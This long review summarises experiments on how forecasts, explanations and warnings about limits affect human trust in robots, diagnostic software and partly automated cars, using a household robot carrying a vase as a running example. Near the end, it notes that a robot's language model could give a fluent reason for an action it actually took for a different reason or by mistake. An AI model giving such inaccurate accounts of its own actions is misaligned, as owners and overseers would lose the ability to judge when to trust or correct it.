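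The wording of the warning may partly explain this. Its example of overconfidence was a system that claimed 90% and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the real one. People who took the example literally would have discounted the system's answers too much. But this can't explain the results for the underconfident system, because participants who learned that their system was better than it claimed still didn't use it significantly more.

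In both groups, people who received the warning had less trust in the system's answers as well as in its percentages, although the answers were as good as before. A bad forecaster can still be good at the job. A robot that claims 80% and manages 95% is worth using, but these results suggest that an owner who catches it making bad forecasts may also stop trusting it with the vase. (Li and colleagues ran the two experiments separately, so the comparisons between them are less secure than those within each.)

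### When people hear only about limits in general

Designers who can't predict whether a system will succeed at a particular task may still be able to describe its weaknesses. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 418 people in the United Kingdom and a program that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. This program isn't a robot either, and participants rated its predictions without deciding whether to rely on them.

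Before they started, participants saw one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth had both and also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the program's result. Everyone then judged 15 cases. For each, they saw the program's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas of the picture that had influenced it.

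People who saw the limitation rated individual predictions differently from people who saw no examples, but not consistently across the analyses. Their overall trust in the program did not differ reliably once Ventura and colleagues accounted for how trusting people had been beforehand. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. In the main analysis, which of the five sets of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the program's real performance, and the introduction explained about 3% more. But real performance differed between the sets on most measures, so even if everyone had rated every prediction 70 out of 100 without looking, they would have been closer to the truth with some sets than with others.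 The ratings themselves allow a fairer comparison. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in ratings and the introduction a further 5.4%, so both had small effects of about the same size.

Participants' judgements also did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right. They could not have learned this from the warning either, because it described a general weakness of the program. Similarly, an owner who reads that her robot "may struggle in poor light" still has to decide whether the kitchen is too dark this evening.

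A robot can also mention a limit for social reasons. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, showed 364 people videos of a real mobile robot that guided a visitor through a building. The robot couldn't press lift buttons, so it had to ask the visitor to press them. In some versions it added remarks such as "I can't quite reach the buttons" and "good thing you're here to do that for me".

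These remarks made people like the robot more (3.77 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale) and made it much clearer when and why it needed help. People were also slightly more willing to use the robot (4.57 versus 4.26 out of 7), but their trust in it did not change significantly. Further analysis suggested that they were more willing to use it because they liked it more, and the extra clarity did not seem to contribute.

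This result is awkward for anyone who hopes that admitting a robot's limits will improve delegation. The remarks contained nothing about how likely the robot was to get lost. They were also friendly, and the friendliness alone may have won people over. If a clumsy household robot apologised charmingly for its clumsiness, people might give it more fragile things to carry, when the warning should lead them to give it fewer.

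### Forecasts for robots that learn

The simulations in the grid and delivery experiments used a model of the task that engineers had written. A household robot that runs on a foundation model may have no such model to simulate, because its engineers can't list everything that might happen when it reaches for an unfamiliar vase. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that outcome predictions are much harder to obtain for robots that learn what to do without a model of the task. Their method also assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly, but a robot that misjudges where the shelf ends will drop the vase even if its plan is good.

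One way around this is to learn the missing model too. Conlon and colleagues' 2024 method can use a neural network to predict what will happen next, as long as the software can run simulations with it. But errors in the learned model will carry over into the forecast.

Another approach is to train a second network to predict whether the first will succeed. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), a paper from the American research company HRL Laboratories, describes a test of this approach. The test again involved no robot, only software that labels pictures of animals and vehicles. Such software produces a probability for each possible label, and engineers often use the highest one as a measure of confidence, but it can be high even when the label is wrong. The researchers instead trained the second network on examples of right and wrong labels.

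Sixteen people, in two rounds of eight, worked with both versions of the software, each right 80% of the time. Before every picture, the software indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in. The team scored nothing for a picture if the participant took over needlessly or failed to step in when the software's label was wrong. With the trained forecasts, participants' trust was about 40% higher and the team's performance was about 5% better.

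The participants were a very small group from the company that did the research, so the exact figures don't mean much. The timing is more informative, because the software showed its confidence percentage only after the participant had decided. Any help with that decision therefore had to come from the request for assistance. A household robot could similarly ask its owner to stay before it picks up the vase.

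The increase in trust is harder to judge, because the improved version was no better at labelling pictures, only at detecting when it needed help. People had good reason to value that, but a single trust rating can't show whether they understood the difference or had come to think that the software made fewer mistakes.

According to the paper, engineers can adapt the same idea to systems that learn by trial and error, updating the forecast as the task goes on. For a robot, the second network would need examples of successes and failures at physical tasks, which take far longer to collect than labelled pictures. Examples would be scarcest for the unusual requests that owners are least able to judge for themselves.

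## When do explanations reassure people without informing them?

Unlike a forecast, which gives an owner a probability, an explanation gives her a reason, such as what the robot's sensors have detected, why it chose one shelf over another, or why it sometimes drops things. Explanations often raise people's trust, but an owner can feel much better about a robot without knowing any more about when to let it work unsupervised.

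### How to tell the difference

An explanation informs people if it raises their trust in a reliable robot and lowers their trust in an unreliable one, or if it helps them predict what the robot will do. It reassures them without informing them if it raises their trust in both robots, or if an empty explanation, which has the form of a reason but no content, works just as well.

Whether an explanation informs people depends on its content. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time, so the odds of success are 4 to 1. It announces "the shelf is clear" before 90% of its successes but only 30% of its failures. An owner who hears this should triple the odds to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance of success. If she doesn't hear it, the odds drop to 4 to 7, or 36%. Suppose the robot instead announces "I have planned a safe route" before every attempt. That sounds at least as good, but the odds stay at 4 to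 1 because the robot says the same thing before its failures.

If watching the robot costs the owner €2, as before, and a failure would make a €4 mess, "the shelf is clear" is useful because she can leave when she hears it and stay when she doesn't. If the robot is handling a €40 vase, hearing it isn't enough to justify leaving, because she would need a 95% chance of success.

Reassurance can still do some good. An owner who trusts a good robot too little will make better decisions if her trust rises for any reason. But the same reassurance will lead the owner of a bad robot to make worse decisions.

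### Knowing why a machine makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes early experiments in which students judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Those who knew the reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more.

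That is an improvement when the aid is reliable, because the students had overreacted to a few mistakes. But they received the explanation before they began, and it wasn't designed to help them identify wrong answers. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, therefore suggest that it served more or less as an "excuse" for the aid's errors. An excuse can also make people more forgiving of an unreliable aid.

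A general explanation can be informative if it describes when a robot is likely to fail and people can recognise those conditions. If a robot drops a tumbler and its owner learns that its camera struggles with glass, she has reason to keep trusting it with plastic cups but to watch it with a crystal vase. If she remembers only that there was a good reason for the accident, she may leave it alone with the vase too.

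### Explanations with nothing in them

People sometimes respond to the form of an explanation rather than its content. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she added "because I'm in a rush". But 93% also agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

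*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) also tested empty explanations, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in computing used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

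| Number of people out of ten who… | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it used the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Found the scope and content of the explanations just right | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The difference in trust between people who saw no explanation and those who saw an empty one is unlikely to be luck, even with such small groups (two against nine would happen by chance about 0.5% of the time). But the study can't show that the empty explanations were as good as the real ones. Six people who read real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three who read empty ones. On understanding, four people in the real group strongly agreed, compared with none in the empty group.

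The empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal, a salad, would give the best result, on the grounds that the algorithm had calculated it. That reason is vacuous, but the promise is still a claim about the salad, and some participants mentioned it when they explained their choices. They may have been reassured by this unsupported promise, which would be more ordinary than being fooled by the word "because".

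Eiband and colleagues chose a low-risk task to match the request to copy five pages, and they don't know whether the effect would hold for more important decisions. An owner with a vase at risk might read an explanation more carefully. They sensibly advise other researchers to include a group that gets empty explanations, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the content made any difference. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, used such a group in an experiment with 37 adolescents and a program that recommends maths exercises. None of the robot experiments described below had such a group.

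### A faulty robot that explained itself

Wang and colleagues varied the robot's reliability as well as its explanations. In their online game, each participant went on three missions with a simulated scout robot, searching eight buildings per mission. The robot scanned each building with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for chemical and other weapons, then declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Using the gear took extra time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

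The analysis covered 140 people. Some had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so about one recommendation in six was wrong. In both cases, the robot either gave only its recommendation, added its confidence level ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or listed what each sensor had found.

Explanations greatly affected both trust and decisions when the robot was faulty, but had no significant effect on anything when it was perfect.

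| Faulty robot's explanation | Trust in its ability (out of 7) | Correct decisions | Followed it when it was right | Overruled it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 72% | 78% | 43% |
| Confidence level | 6.15 | 92% | 96% | 72% |
| Sensor readings | 6.07 | 87% | 91% | 66% |

The last two columns are estimates, because Wang and colleagues report only how often people followed the robot and how often they were correct. A decision is correct if the person follows a right recommendation or overrules a wrong one. If c is the share of recommendations people followed, k the share of their decisions that were correct, and e the robot's error rate, the share of decisions in which they caught an error is

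(k − c + e) / 2.

For people without explanations, this is (71.9 − 74.2 + 16.7) / 2, or about 7% of all decisions, out of the 17% in which the robot was wrong. The error rate can't have been exactly the same in every group, because people who died had to search some buildings again, but the pattern is similar with rates of 10% or 20%.

By one part of the test, these explanations only reassured people. Trust in the faulty robot rose by almost two points, although a good explanation of a faulty robot should lower it. Without explanations, people rated the perfect robot 2.08 points higher than the faulty one, but the difference fell to 0.03 when both robots stated their confidence. From the trust scores alone, one would conclude that the explanations had hidden the fault.

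By the other measure, the explanations clearly informed people. Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been right about 83% of the time. People without explanations were right less often than that, and people with explanations were right more often. They could hardly have done so just by trusting the robot more, because they had to know when to disagree with it. They could tell because the explanations changed when the robot was likely to be wrong. For example, if the broken camera detected nothing while the microphone picked up a hostile conversation, the robot stated lower confidence and the list of readings showed the conflict.

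The two results are compatible if participants were rating how useful the robot was. A scout that misses some gunmen but indicates when it is unsure is more useful than one that misses them without warning, so it deserves more trust. Wang and colleagues suggest this interpretation. Some of the increase in trust may also have come from receiving any explanation at all, and ruling that out would have required a comparison group whose explanations contained no useful information.

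A rise in trust in an unreliable robot is a warning sign rather than proof that its explanations inform people. When trust and decisions conflict, the decisions are better evidence because they show whether people can tell the robot's good recommendations from its bad ones. But the participants heard each recommendation before deciding. An owner who has left the house can't overrule a robot that is 55% confident about the shelf, so she would need the explanation before leaving for it to be equally useful.

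### The Army's squad robot

The US Army has studied explanations in a series of experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that travels with an infantry squad. The researchers sort what a robot can reveal into three levels: its current state and plans, the reasoning behind them, and what it expects to happen next, including how uncertain it is. They call a robot more transparent when it reveals more of these levels.

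In the first experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robot on a map. One group saw icons for the robot's battery, communications and other resources. A second group also saw zones that helped or hindered the robot, such as rough ground or areas open to shelling, and a third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty. The researchers regularly asked questions such as "Which resources were last reduced?" to test the students' understanding rather than have them rate it themselves.

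The three groups scored nearly the same, at 78%, 78% and 76%, on the four questions that the researchers compared across all of them. Only the middle group's trust rose during the experiment, from 57.2 to 60.7 on an altered version of Jian's scale that runs from 11 to 77. This rise may reflect reassurance, but the evidence is weak because the result only just reached significance (p = .045), there was no similar result on a second trust scale, and the group with the fullest display had started out more trusting than the other two.

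The extra information also couldn't help with the shared questions. When asked why a resource had fallen, the two groups who could see the zones were right 86% and 79% of the time, so they had understood what the display showed them. The people who couldn't see the zones scored 31%. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the comparison as unfair to those people, who had no way to find the reason and whose correct answer was "I don't know". They seem to have given that answer less than a third of the time, which would mean that most of their answers were guesses about a cause they couldn't see.

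The second experiment had a clearer result. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 people monitor the robot while also looking out for threats. With more transparent displays, people understood better what the robot was doing and trusted it more. But the abstract doesn't mention varying the robot's reliability, and without that we can't tell whether people would have trusted an unreliable robot any less.

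Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, added the missing comparison. Participants watched several simulated squads of soldiers and robots cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but some robots occasionally misinterpreted events and responded incorrectly. Every robot reported its actions, the reasons for them and the result it expected. Some also gave the logic behind those reasons.

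The extra detail didn't significantly improve people's awareness of the situation or their performance at spotting targets. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), a press article about the experiment, people who saw the robot make an error trusted it less and expected it to be less reliable, however much it had explained. Their ratings recovered slowly if it made no more mistakes. More detail raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

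This differs from the camouflage study, where an explanation did soften the effect of errors. One likely cause is that even the less transparent robots in the Army experiment gave their reasons, so the experiment compared some explanation with more. Most of the reassurance may come from the first reason a robot gives. The explanations also differed in content. The students had learned why the aid might fail, while the squad robot explained what it was doing, apparently including when it had misunderstood.

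People who saw an error also became less confident in their own assessments of the robot, and stayed that way. That seems healthy, at least at first, because they had discovered that they couldn't predict the robot as well as they thought, and none of the stated reasoning had warned them.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), an overview of this experiment series and a related one, concluded that performance "consistently" improved as the agents became more transparent. The first experiment only partly supports this conclusion, and the last one, published after the overview, does not support it.

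### The same explanation before success and failure

Most household robots will eventually do something unexpected, and their owners will want to know why. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied such a moment with 82 people, mostly students, in a virtual military mission. A four-legged robot led each participant to where a helicopter would drop supplies. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, but during the mission it suddenly left the planned route.

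The robot told half of the participants that it had found a faster route "because the river had dried up". With the rest, it turned without saying anything. At the end, half of each group read that the riverbed was dry and that they had arrived two minutes early. The others read that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and that the mission had failed.

The detour damaged trust only when the robot didn't explain it. Just after the turn, people rated the robot that explained itself 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. Just before the outcome, people who had heard the explanation trusted the robot about equally whether they were about to reach the supplies or the quicksand. The robot gave the same explanation in both cases, so they could hardly have told them apart. The explanation was equivalent to "I have planned a safe route", and it was also wrong for half of the people who heard it,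 because the river had not fully dried up.

The outcome then changed trust by 1.6 points, and by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself. But the robot that explained itself kept an average advantage of 0.8 points. A silent robot that had arrived early was not trusted significantly more than one that had explained itself and led its team into quicksand, although with about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

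A robot that swerves silently may have a broken sensor. The announcement made that less likely, so it informed people about why the robot had turned. It didn't inform them about whether the detour would work, and their trust depended on both.

The robot's voice may also have helped. Kox and colleagues argue that speech alone can't explain the result, because the talking robot also gave updates throughout the training mission, where they made no difference to trust. That is reasonable, but a voice may be comforting mainly when something odd has just happened. A third robot that announced "turning right, because the route has changed" would have settled the question.

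Participants had to follow the robot wherever it went, so the study measures how they felt about the detour, not whether they would have allowed it. The groups also seem to have differed by chance. Before the detour, when both groups had been treated the same, people who would later read about a success already rated the robot as more benevolent than those who would read about a failure.

Kox and colleagues expected the explanation to matter more than the outcome. One reason was an earlier study in which a humanoid robot helped people make an omelette, and they preferred an expressive robot that made mistakes to a more efficient one. The virtual mission suggests that people do care about results once they see them, but an owner who delegates a task may not see the results until she gets home.

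### Feeling that you understand

People's ratings of how well they understand a robot partly reflect how well it performs. In the building search, people rated statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process". Among those who received no explanation, ratings averaged 5.82 out of 7 with the perfect robot and 3.66 with the faulty one. Neither group had learned anything about how the robot made decisions, but the group with the perfect robot had seen no surprising behavior to explain.

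Stating a confidence level raised the figure for the faulty robot to 5.51, almost as much as listing the sensor readings did (5.71). Wang and colleagues find this concerning, because a percentage contains no information about how the robot works. Hearing "78% confident" can teach a person when to be careful, but not that the camera is broken. Perceived information sufficiency is about having enough information to decide about the next building, and she may well have that. She may be wrong only in thinking that she understands the robot.

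Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked whether people understood as much as they claimed. They propose testing this by having participants choose between body armour and a chemical suit, instead of offering a single set of protective gear. Participants who have worked out that the camera misses gunmen will choose the armour even when the robot reports that a building is safe, while those who only have a vague sense that the robot is unreliable won't know which to pick.

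Researchers could easily run a household version. They could show people a robot that misjudges distances but grips well, have it explain itself, and ask whether they would rather move a vase closer or wrap it in a towel. They could also ask people to rate their understanding of the robot before and after the explanation. If the explanation raises the ratings but not the share of people who choose correctly, it has produced only a feeling of understanding, like the illusion of explanatory depth people have about zips.

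Such comparisons seem to be rare for robots. Selkowitz and colleagues measured the right two things, people's awareness of what the robot was doing and their confidence in that awareness. But the awareness questions in this line of research are mostly about what the display shows, while an owner needs to know what the robot will do next.

The comparison matters more now that robots can use large language models to talk. The scout robot planned with a version of the Markov decision process in which the robot can't observe the true situation and has to estimate it from its sensors. Its explanations came from the same model. Software inserted the robot's own estimates and readings into set sentences, so a confidence of 78% was reported as 78%.

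A language model has no such restriction. It may run separately from the model that moves the gripper, and it can produce a sensible reason for almost any action, including one the robot took for a different reason or by mistake. If its explanations are equally good before failures and successes, they would leave the owner's odds unchanged in the earlier arithmetic. A fluent explanation isn't necessarily false, but fluency removes a clue that people might otherwise use to tell when a robot is confused.

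There is little evidence yet on how people respond to dialogue with robots. Kox and colleagues cite a study in which adding language models to robots contributed to higher trust, and they hope that real dialogue would make people more understanding and forgiving when a robot's plan fails. Dialogue could help an owner who asks good questions. But forgiveness is a form of reassurance, and its value depends on whether the robot will do better next time.

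### What explanations are good for anyway

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't improve delegation. People made about equally good decisions with the faulty scout robot whether it stated its confidence or listed its readings, but only the readings could help them find the fault. If a robot keeps missing the shelf, its owner can do little with a report that it is 60% confident, but she can wipe the lens if it reports that its left camera shows only grey. The robot that asked visitors to press lift buttons also relied on people's help, and its explanations made it clearer to them when and why it needed them.

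Explanations also help people decide who is responsible. Suppose a vase breaks while the owner is out. She has a case against the manufacturer if the robot's record shows that its gripper lost power, but not if it shows that she told the robot to put the vase on the shelf where the cat sleeps. The explanation comes too late to improve her decision to delegate that morning, but it affects who pays for the vase and what she changes before leaving the robot alone again.

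A stated reason also gives people something to object to. A participant who knew the river might have doubted that the bed was firm. She would have known from the robot's announcement which assumption to challenge, but she had no way to reply. Kox and colleagues recommend that a robot ask permission before it departs from a plan, or that people agree in advance on when it may do so. Either would let an owner use what she knows about her own house, where she will often be better informed than the robot.

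An explanation has to be true to inform someone, but its truth matters less if the aim is only to calm them down. If a robot drops a vase and tells its owner that its gripper pads were wet, she will dry the pads. But if it had misjudged the distance to the shelf, it will drop the next vase too, and she will have left it unsupervised because she thought she had fixed the problem.

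## What happens when drivers are told the limits of an automated car?

More ordinary people have probably supervised a partly automated car than any other autonomous machine. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) reports that by 2021, 92% of new car models in the United States were available with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. Half of new models offered both this and lane keeping assist, which steers to keep the car in its lane. Researchers have surveyed drivers of these cars, trained them and observed them on the road, where mistakes can be fatal.

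Telling drivers about an automated car's limits has had mixed results. A reassuring or cautious introduction can change how closely drivers watch the road, but long lists of limits have done much less to help them decide when to take over.

### What the driver still has to do

SAE International, an engineering organisation, sorts automated cars into levels. A car that is controlling both its steering and its speed is at Level 2, or partial automation, if the driver still has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over, whether or not the car warns her. At Level 3, she can do something else until the car signals her to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions and can stop safely if something goes wrong.

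A driver can therefore rely on a Level 2 car but can never delegate the driving to it. She is like the robot owner who stays beside the shelf to catch the vase. Suppose she values the attention she spends watching the road at €2 per trip, and a crash would cost €20,000. By the earlier formula, she should stop watching only if the car completes more than 99.99% of such trips without needing her.

Many drivers look away regardless. DeGuzman cites recordings of everyday driving in which people were five times as likely to browse on their phones with both systems on as with both off. Part of that difference may come from the roads, since drivers may switch the systems on along easy stretches, where they would have taken more risks anyway. But US crash investigators have said that inattention contributed to several fatal collisions involving these systems.

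Between July 2021 and May 2022, the US road safety regulator received reports of 367 crashes in cars using both systems. It knew how badly people were hurt in 98 of them, six of which were fatal. We can't tell from these numbers whether the systems make driving more dangerous, because they don't include how far people drove with the systems on or how many crashes the systems prevented.

### Reassuring and cautious introductions

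In a 2018 simulator study that DeGuzman reviews, Körber, Baseler and Bengler varied only what people heard before they drove. Forty people took a 17-minute motorway trip in a Level 3 car. One group's introduction promoted trust by making take-overs seem rare and not very critical, while the other's emphasized the car's limits more.

People who heard the reassuring version trusted the car more, and they looked less at the road and more at a task on a separate display. When a stationary vehicle blocked their lane, they took 1.15 seconds longer on average to take over, enough time for a car at 120 km/h to travel about 38 metres. Six of them hit the vehicle, compared with none in the other group. If the groups were the same size, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

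This is some of the clearest evidence that words alone can change how people supervise a machine. But the study had no group with a neutral introduction, so the cautious version may have made people safer, or the reassuring version may have made them less safe, or both. The reassured drivers also had between 3.65 and 5 times the odds of overruling the car in two situations where taking over was optional, which fits poorly with the other results.

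In another experiment that DeGuzman describes, Singer and Jenness (2020) trained people to use a real car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assist, varying both the system's name and its description. Some learned about "AutonoDrive" from optimistic materials, and others learned about "DriveAssist" from more realistic ones. Both sets of materials included the system's limits, but people in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to think the car could handle situations beyond its abilities, and they spent more time with their hands off the wheel.

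Singer and Jenness's results show that accurate warnings may not cancel out an optimistic presentation. This is a problem for any carmaker that advertises a system as nearly self-driving and explains its limits only in the manual. Because Singer and Jenness changed the system's name and the tone together, their results don't show how much the name matters by itself.

The experiment also compared three ways of teaching the same content: a written manual, a video and a demonstration on the road. People found the demonstration the most useful, but it did not clearly improve their knowledge of the system's limits. Drivers who received it then spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals than the other groups did. The demonstration seems to have made people feel better informed and rely more on the car without teaching them more about when it would fail.

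### Why can trust rise when people hear about faults?

Warnings do not always lower trust. In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) put people in a simulated Level 4 car that drove itself around a university campus. Each participant sat in the passenger seat, holding an emergency stop button. On each ten-minute run, the car met five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly stepped in front of it or fog that hid the traffic lights. A weak version could handle one of the five hazards, and a better version could handle four.

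Twenty-one people rode in the weak car and 12 in the better one. Each person rode twice in the same car. Before the second ride, a researcher explained the car's weaknesses and the reasons for them, for instance that its cheap camera recognised objects less well in rain, snow or fog.

| | Weak car, uninformed | Weak car, informed | Better car, uninformed | Better car, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
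| Average trust in the car (out of 100) | 32 | 65 | 54 | 71 |
| People who had an accident | 100% | 38% | 50% or 58% | 42% |
| Unnecessary stops per person | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

(The paper gives two figures for accidents among uninformed people in the better car. With that car, neither the change in accidents nor the change in stops was significant.)

The explanation doubled people's trust in a car that could handle only one hazard in five, and reduced the difference in trust between the two cars from 22 points to 5. Khastgir and colleagues suggest that people had calibrated their trust, but the ratings distinguished less clearly between the cars after the explanation.

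Yet informed people had far fewer accidents in the weak car, so they must have become better at stopping it. The faulty scout robot in the previous section produced the same combination of higher trust and better decisions. Here, the wording of the trust question may explain the combination. Participants read that trusting the system meant believing that "it does what it says on the box". A car that struggled in fog met that definition once the researcher had said it would struggle there.

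The order of events could also explain much of the increase. An accident ended the run, and participants rated their trust afterwards. All 21 people in the weak car gave their first rating just after an accident, and 13 of them gave their second just after avoiding one, which would probably raise their opinion of the car.

Practice could also explain the result, because the informed run always came second. In Khastgir and colleagues' study, a control group of 15 people took two runs without any explanation, and their trust did not change significantly. But they switched versions of the car between runs, so they had no chance to learn the weaknesses of a single car. A control group that rode in the weak car twice would have been a better comparison.

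The unnecessary stops look like a cost of the explanation, and Khastgir and colleagues interpret them as distrust. However, the game rewarded caution. Participants lost 10,000 points for an accident and 200 for an unnecessary stop, and gained 200 for a necessary one. If q is the chance that the car can't handle what is ahead, and failing to stop it would then cause an accident, stopping is worthwhile when

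200q − 200(1 − q) > −10,000q,

which means whenever q is above about 2%. Someone who followed this rule would stop the car unnecessarily many times and still be making good decisions. In the weak car, the extra stops cost people about 440 points on average, while the reduction in accidents saved them about 6,200. People also had less time to make unnecessary stops on their first run, since an accident always cut it short.

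Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, studied what happens when a car fails after its driver has learned that it might. They ran two simulator experiments in which a Level 3 car drove itself along a motorway while participants played a game on a tablet. They paused the drive from time to time and asked participants to rate their trust on a seven-point scale.

In the first experiment, the 31 participants' trust generally rose while the car drove without faults. For about half of them, the car then malfunctioned, signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after the car successfully overtook once more.

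In the second experiment, with 47 people, some participants learned in advance that large reflective surfaces, such as the white side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. They also practised with a malfunction and the safe stop that followed. When the car later malfunctioned, their trust hardly changed (5.75 before and 5.67 after). Among people without this preparation, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered.

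The difference between those two falls in trust is uncertain because it is only about 0.4 points and comes from 23 people. If it is real, being told the reason for the fault probably mattered more than the practice. Everyone in the first experiment had also practised with a malfunction, without being told its cause, and their trust still fell when the car failed again.

Learning about the fault didn't significantly lower people's trust before the main drive either. Their trust averaged 5.19, compared with 5.33 for those who knew less. This may reassure carmakers who worry that honesty will put customers off. But it also means that the fault had little effect on trust, either when people heard about it or when they experienced it. The explanation may have worked as an excuse in advance, like the reasons students were given for an automated aid's errors in the camouflage experiments.

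That would do little harm here because the car always stopped safely. A Level 2 driver who stayed as calm when the car missed a lane marking could end up in the next lane. Kraus and colleagues measured trust and beliefs about the car, so their results don't show whether the information would have helped anyone take over.

### Do drivers who know the limits take over when they should?

Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested this in *Should I take over?* (2019). Twenty-eight people sat in a simulator and watched videos of a partly automated car driving through a city. They pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they thought the car could no longer cope and they would have taken over. The videos also included situations the car could handle, to test whether people would leave it alone when it needed no help.

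One group had received information about the system's abilities and limits, and the other had received none. Overall, the information did not appear to help people choose correctly. DeGuzman attributes this to the difficulty of remembering facts about a system and applying them in changing traffic. With only 28 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little support to the idea that an owner's manual will prepare drivers for these decisions.

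A test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), which DeGuzman also describes, is more worrying because participants drove a real car. They had classroom training on the limits of its automation, and the car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. About 30% still hit an inflatable vehicle in their path. In interviews afterwards, many said they had trusted or expected the car to deal with it.

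These drivers had been told the relevant facts and may well have been looking at the obstacle, but they wrongly expected the car to brake. Cameras that check whether drivers are watching the road may therefore not be enough, because a driver who expects the car to brake can watch an obstacle until the car hits it.

Other studies are more encouraging. In one that DeGuzman cites, drivers who knew that adaptive cruise control doesn't react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they encountered one. In a simulator study by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022), drivers given training based on an owner's manual took over faster than people who had used the system for six months. Drivers with neither training nor experience were the slowest.

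Differences in the timing and amount of information may explain part of the conflict between these results. A driver can more easily watch for one recently learned limit than remember the right one among dozens from a manual read months ago. DeGuzman cites research showing that people gradually forget limits they don't encounter, and encountering them can take a while. In a survey of people who drove Teslas with the Autopilot system, 62% had seen the car do something unexpected at least once, but only 14% had seen this twice or more.

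### Do owners know more than other people?

People who own an automated car have more reason and far more opportunity than anyone else to learn its limits. DeGuzman surveyed drivers online in the United States and Canada to find out whether owners do learn them. The drivers answered 51 questions about adaptive cruise control and a similar set about lane keeping assist, and rated their confidence in each answer.

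Owners of cars with adaptive cruise control knew more about its purpose and how to operate it, answering 59% of those questions correctly compared with 49% for non-owners. But they knew no more about its limits. On questions about limits that applied to every car, owners were right 47% of the time and non-owners 46%. (Participants could answer "I don't know", which counted as not being correct.)

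Only 40% of owners knew that their system might have difficulty with a stationary vehicle ahead. Owners did considerably worse than non-owners on one question, with 63% of owners and 40% of non-owners wrongly believing that the system would have no difficulty if the car in front braked suddenly.

When people were wrong, they usually overestimated the car. Across both systems, they gave wrong answers to between 39% and 45% of the questions where a mistake meant overestimating it, but to less than 25% of those where a mistake meant underestimating it. Their average confidence in these wrong answers was between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7, so many of them felt informed about abilities the car did not have.

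DeGuzman also used signal detection theory to separate knowledge from optimism. Given one ability that cruise control had and one that it lacked, an average owner would rate the real one as more likely about 62% of the time, and an average non-owner about 59%. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Owners were more optimistic, however. They leaned towards saying that the system could do whatever the question described, while non-owners leaned slightly towards saying that it could not.

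Owners also trusted the systems more, but owning the car may not be the cause, because people who distrust automation are less likely to buy such a car. The survey measured each person's trust only once, so it can't show whether the trust or the ownership came first.

Manuals may partly explain the gaps in owners' knowledge. About half of owners said they had read theirs, but those who had were not significantly more likely to score well. The manuals for eight of the 21 manufacturers in the survey did not mention that adaptive cruise control has limited braking power. Only 24% of owners knew about this limit.

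Trial and error was the only learning method that significantly predicted a good score. Owners who had used it had about three times the odds of scoring above half. But DeGuzman tested about ten methods, and even if none made any difference, there would be roughly a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Trial and error is also a dangerous way to learn whether a car brakes for stationary vehicles.

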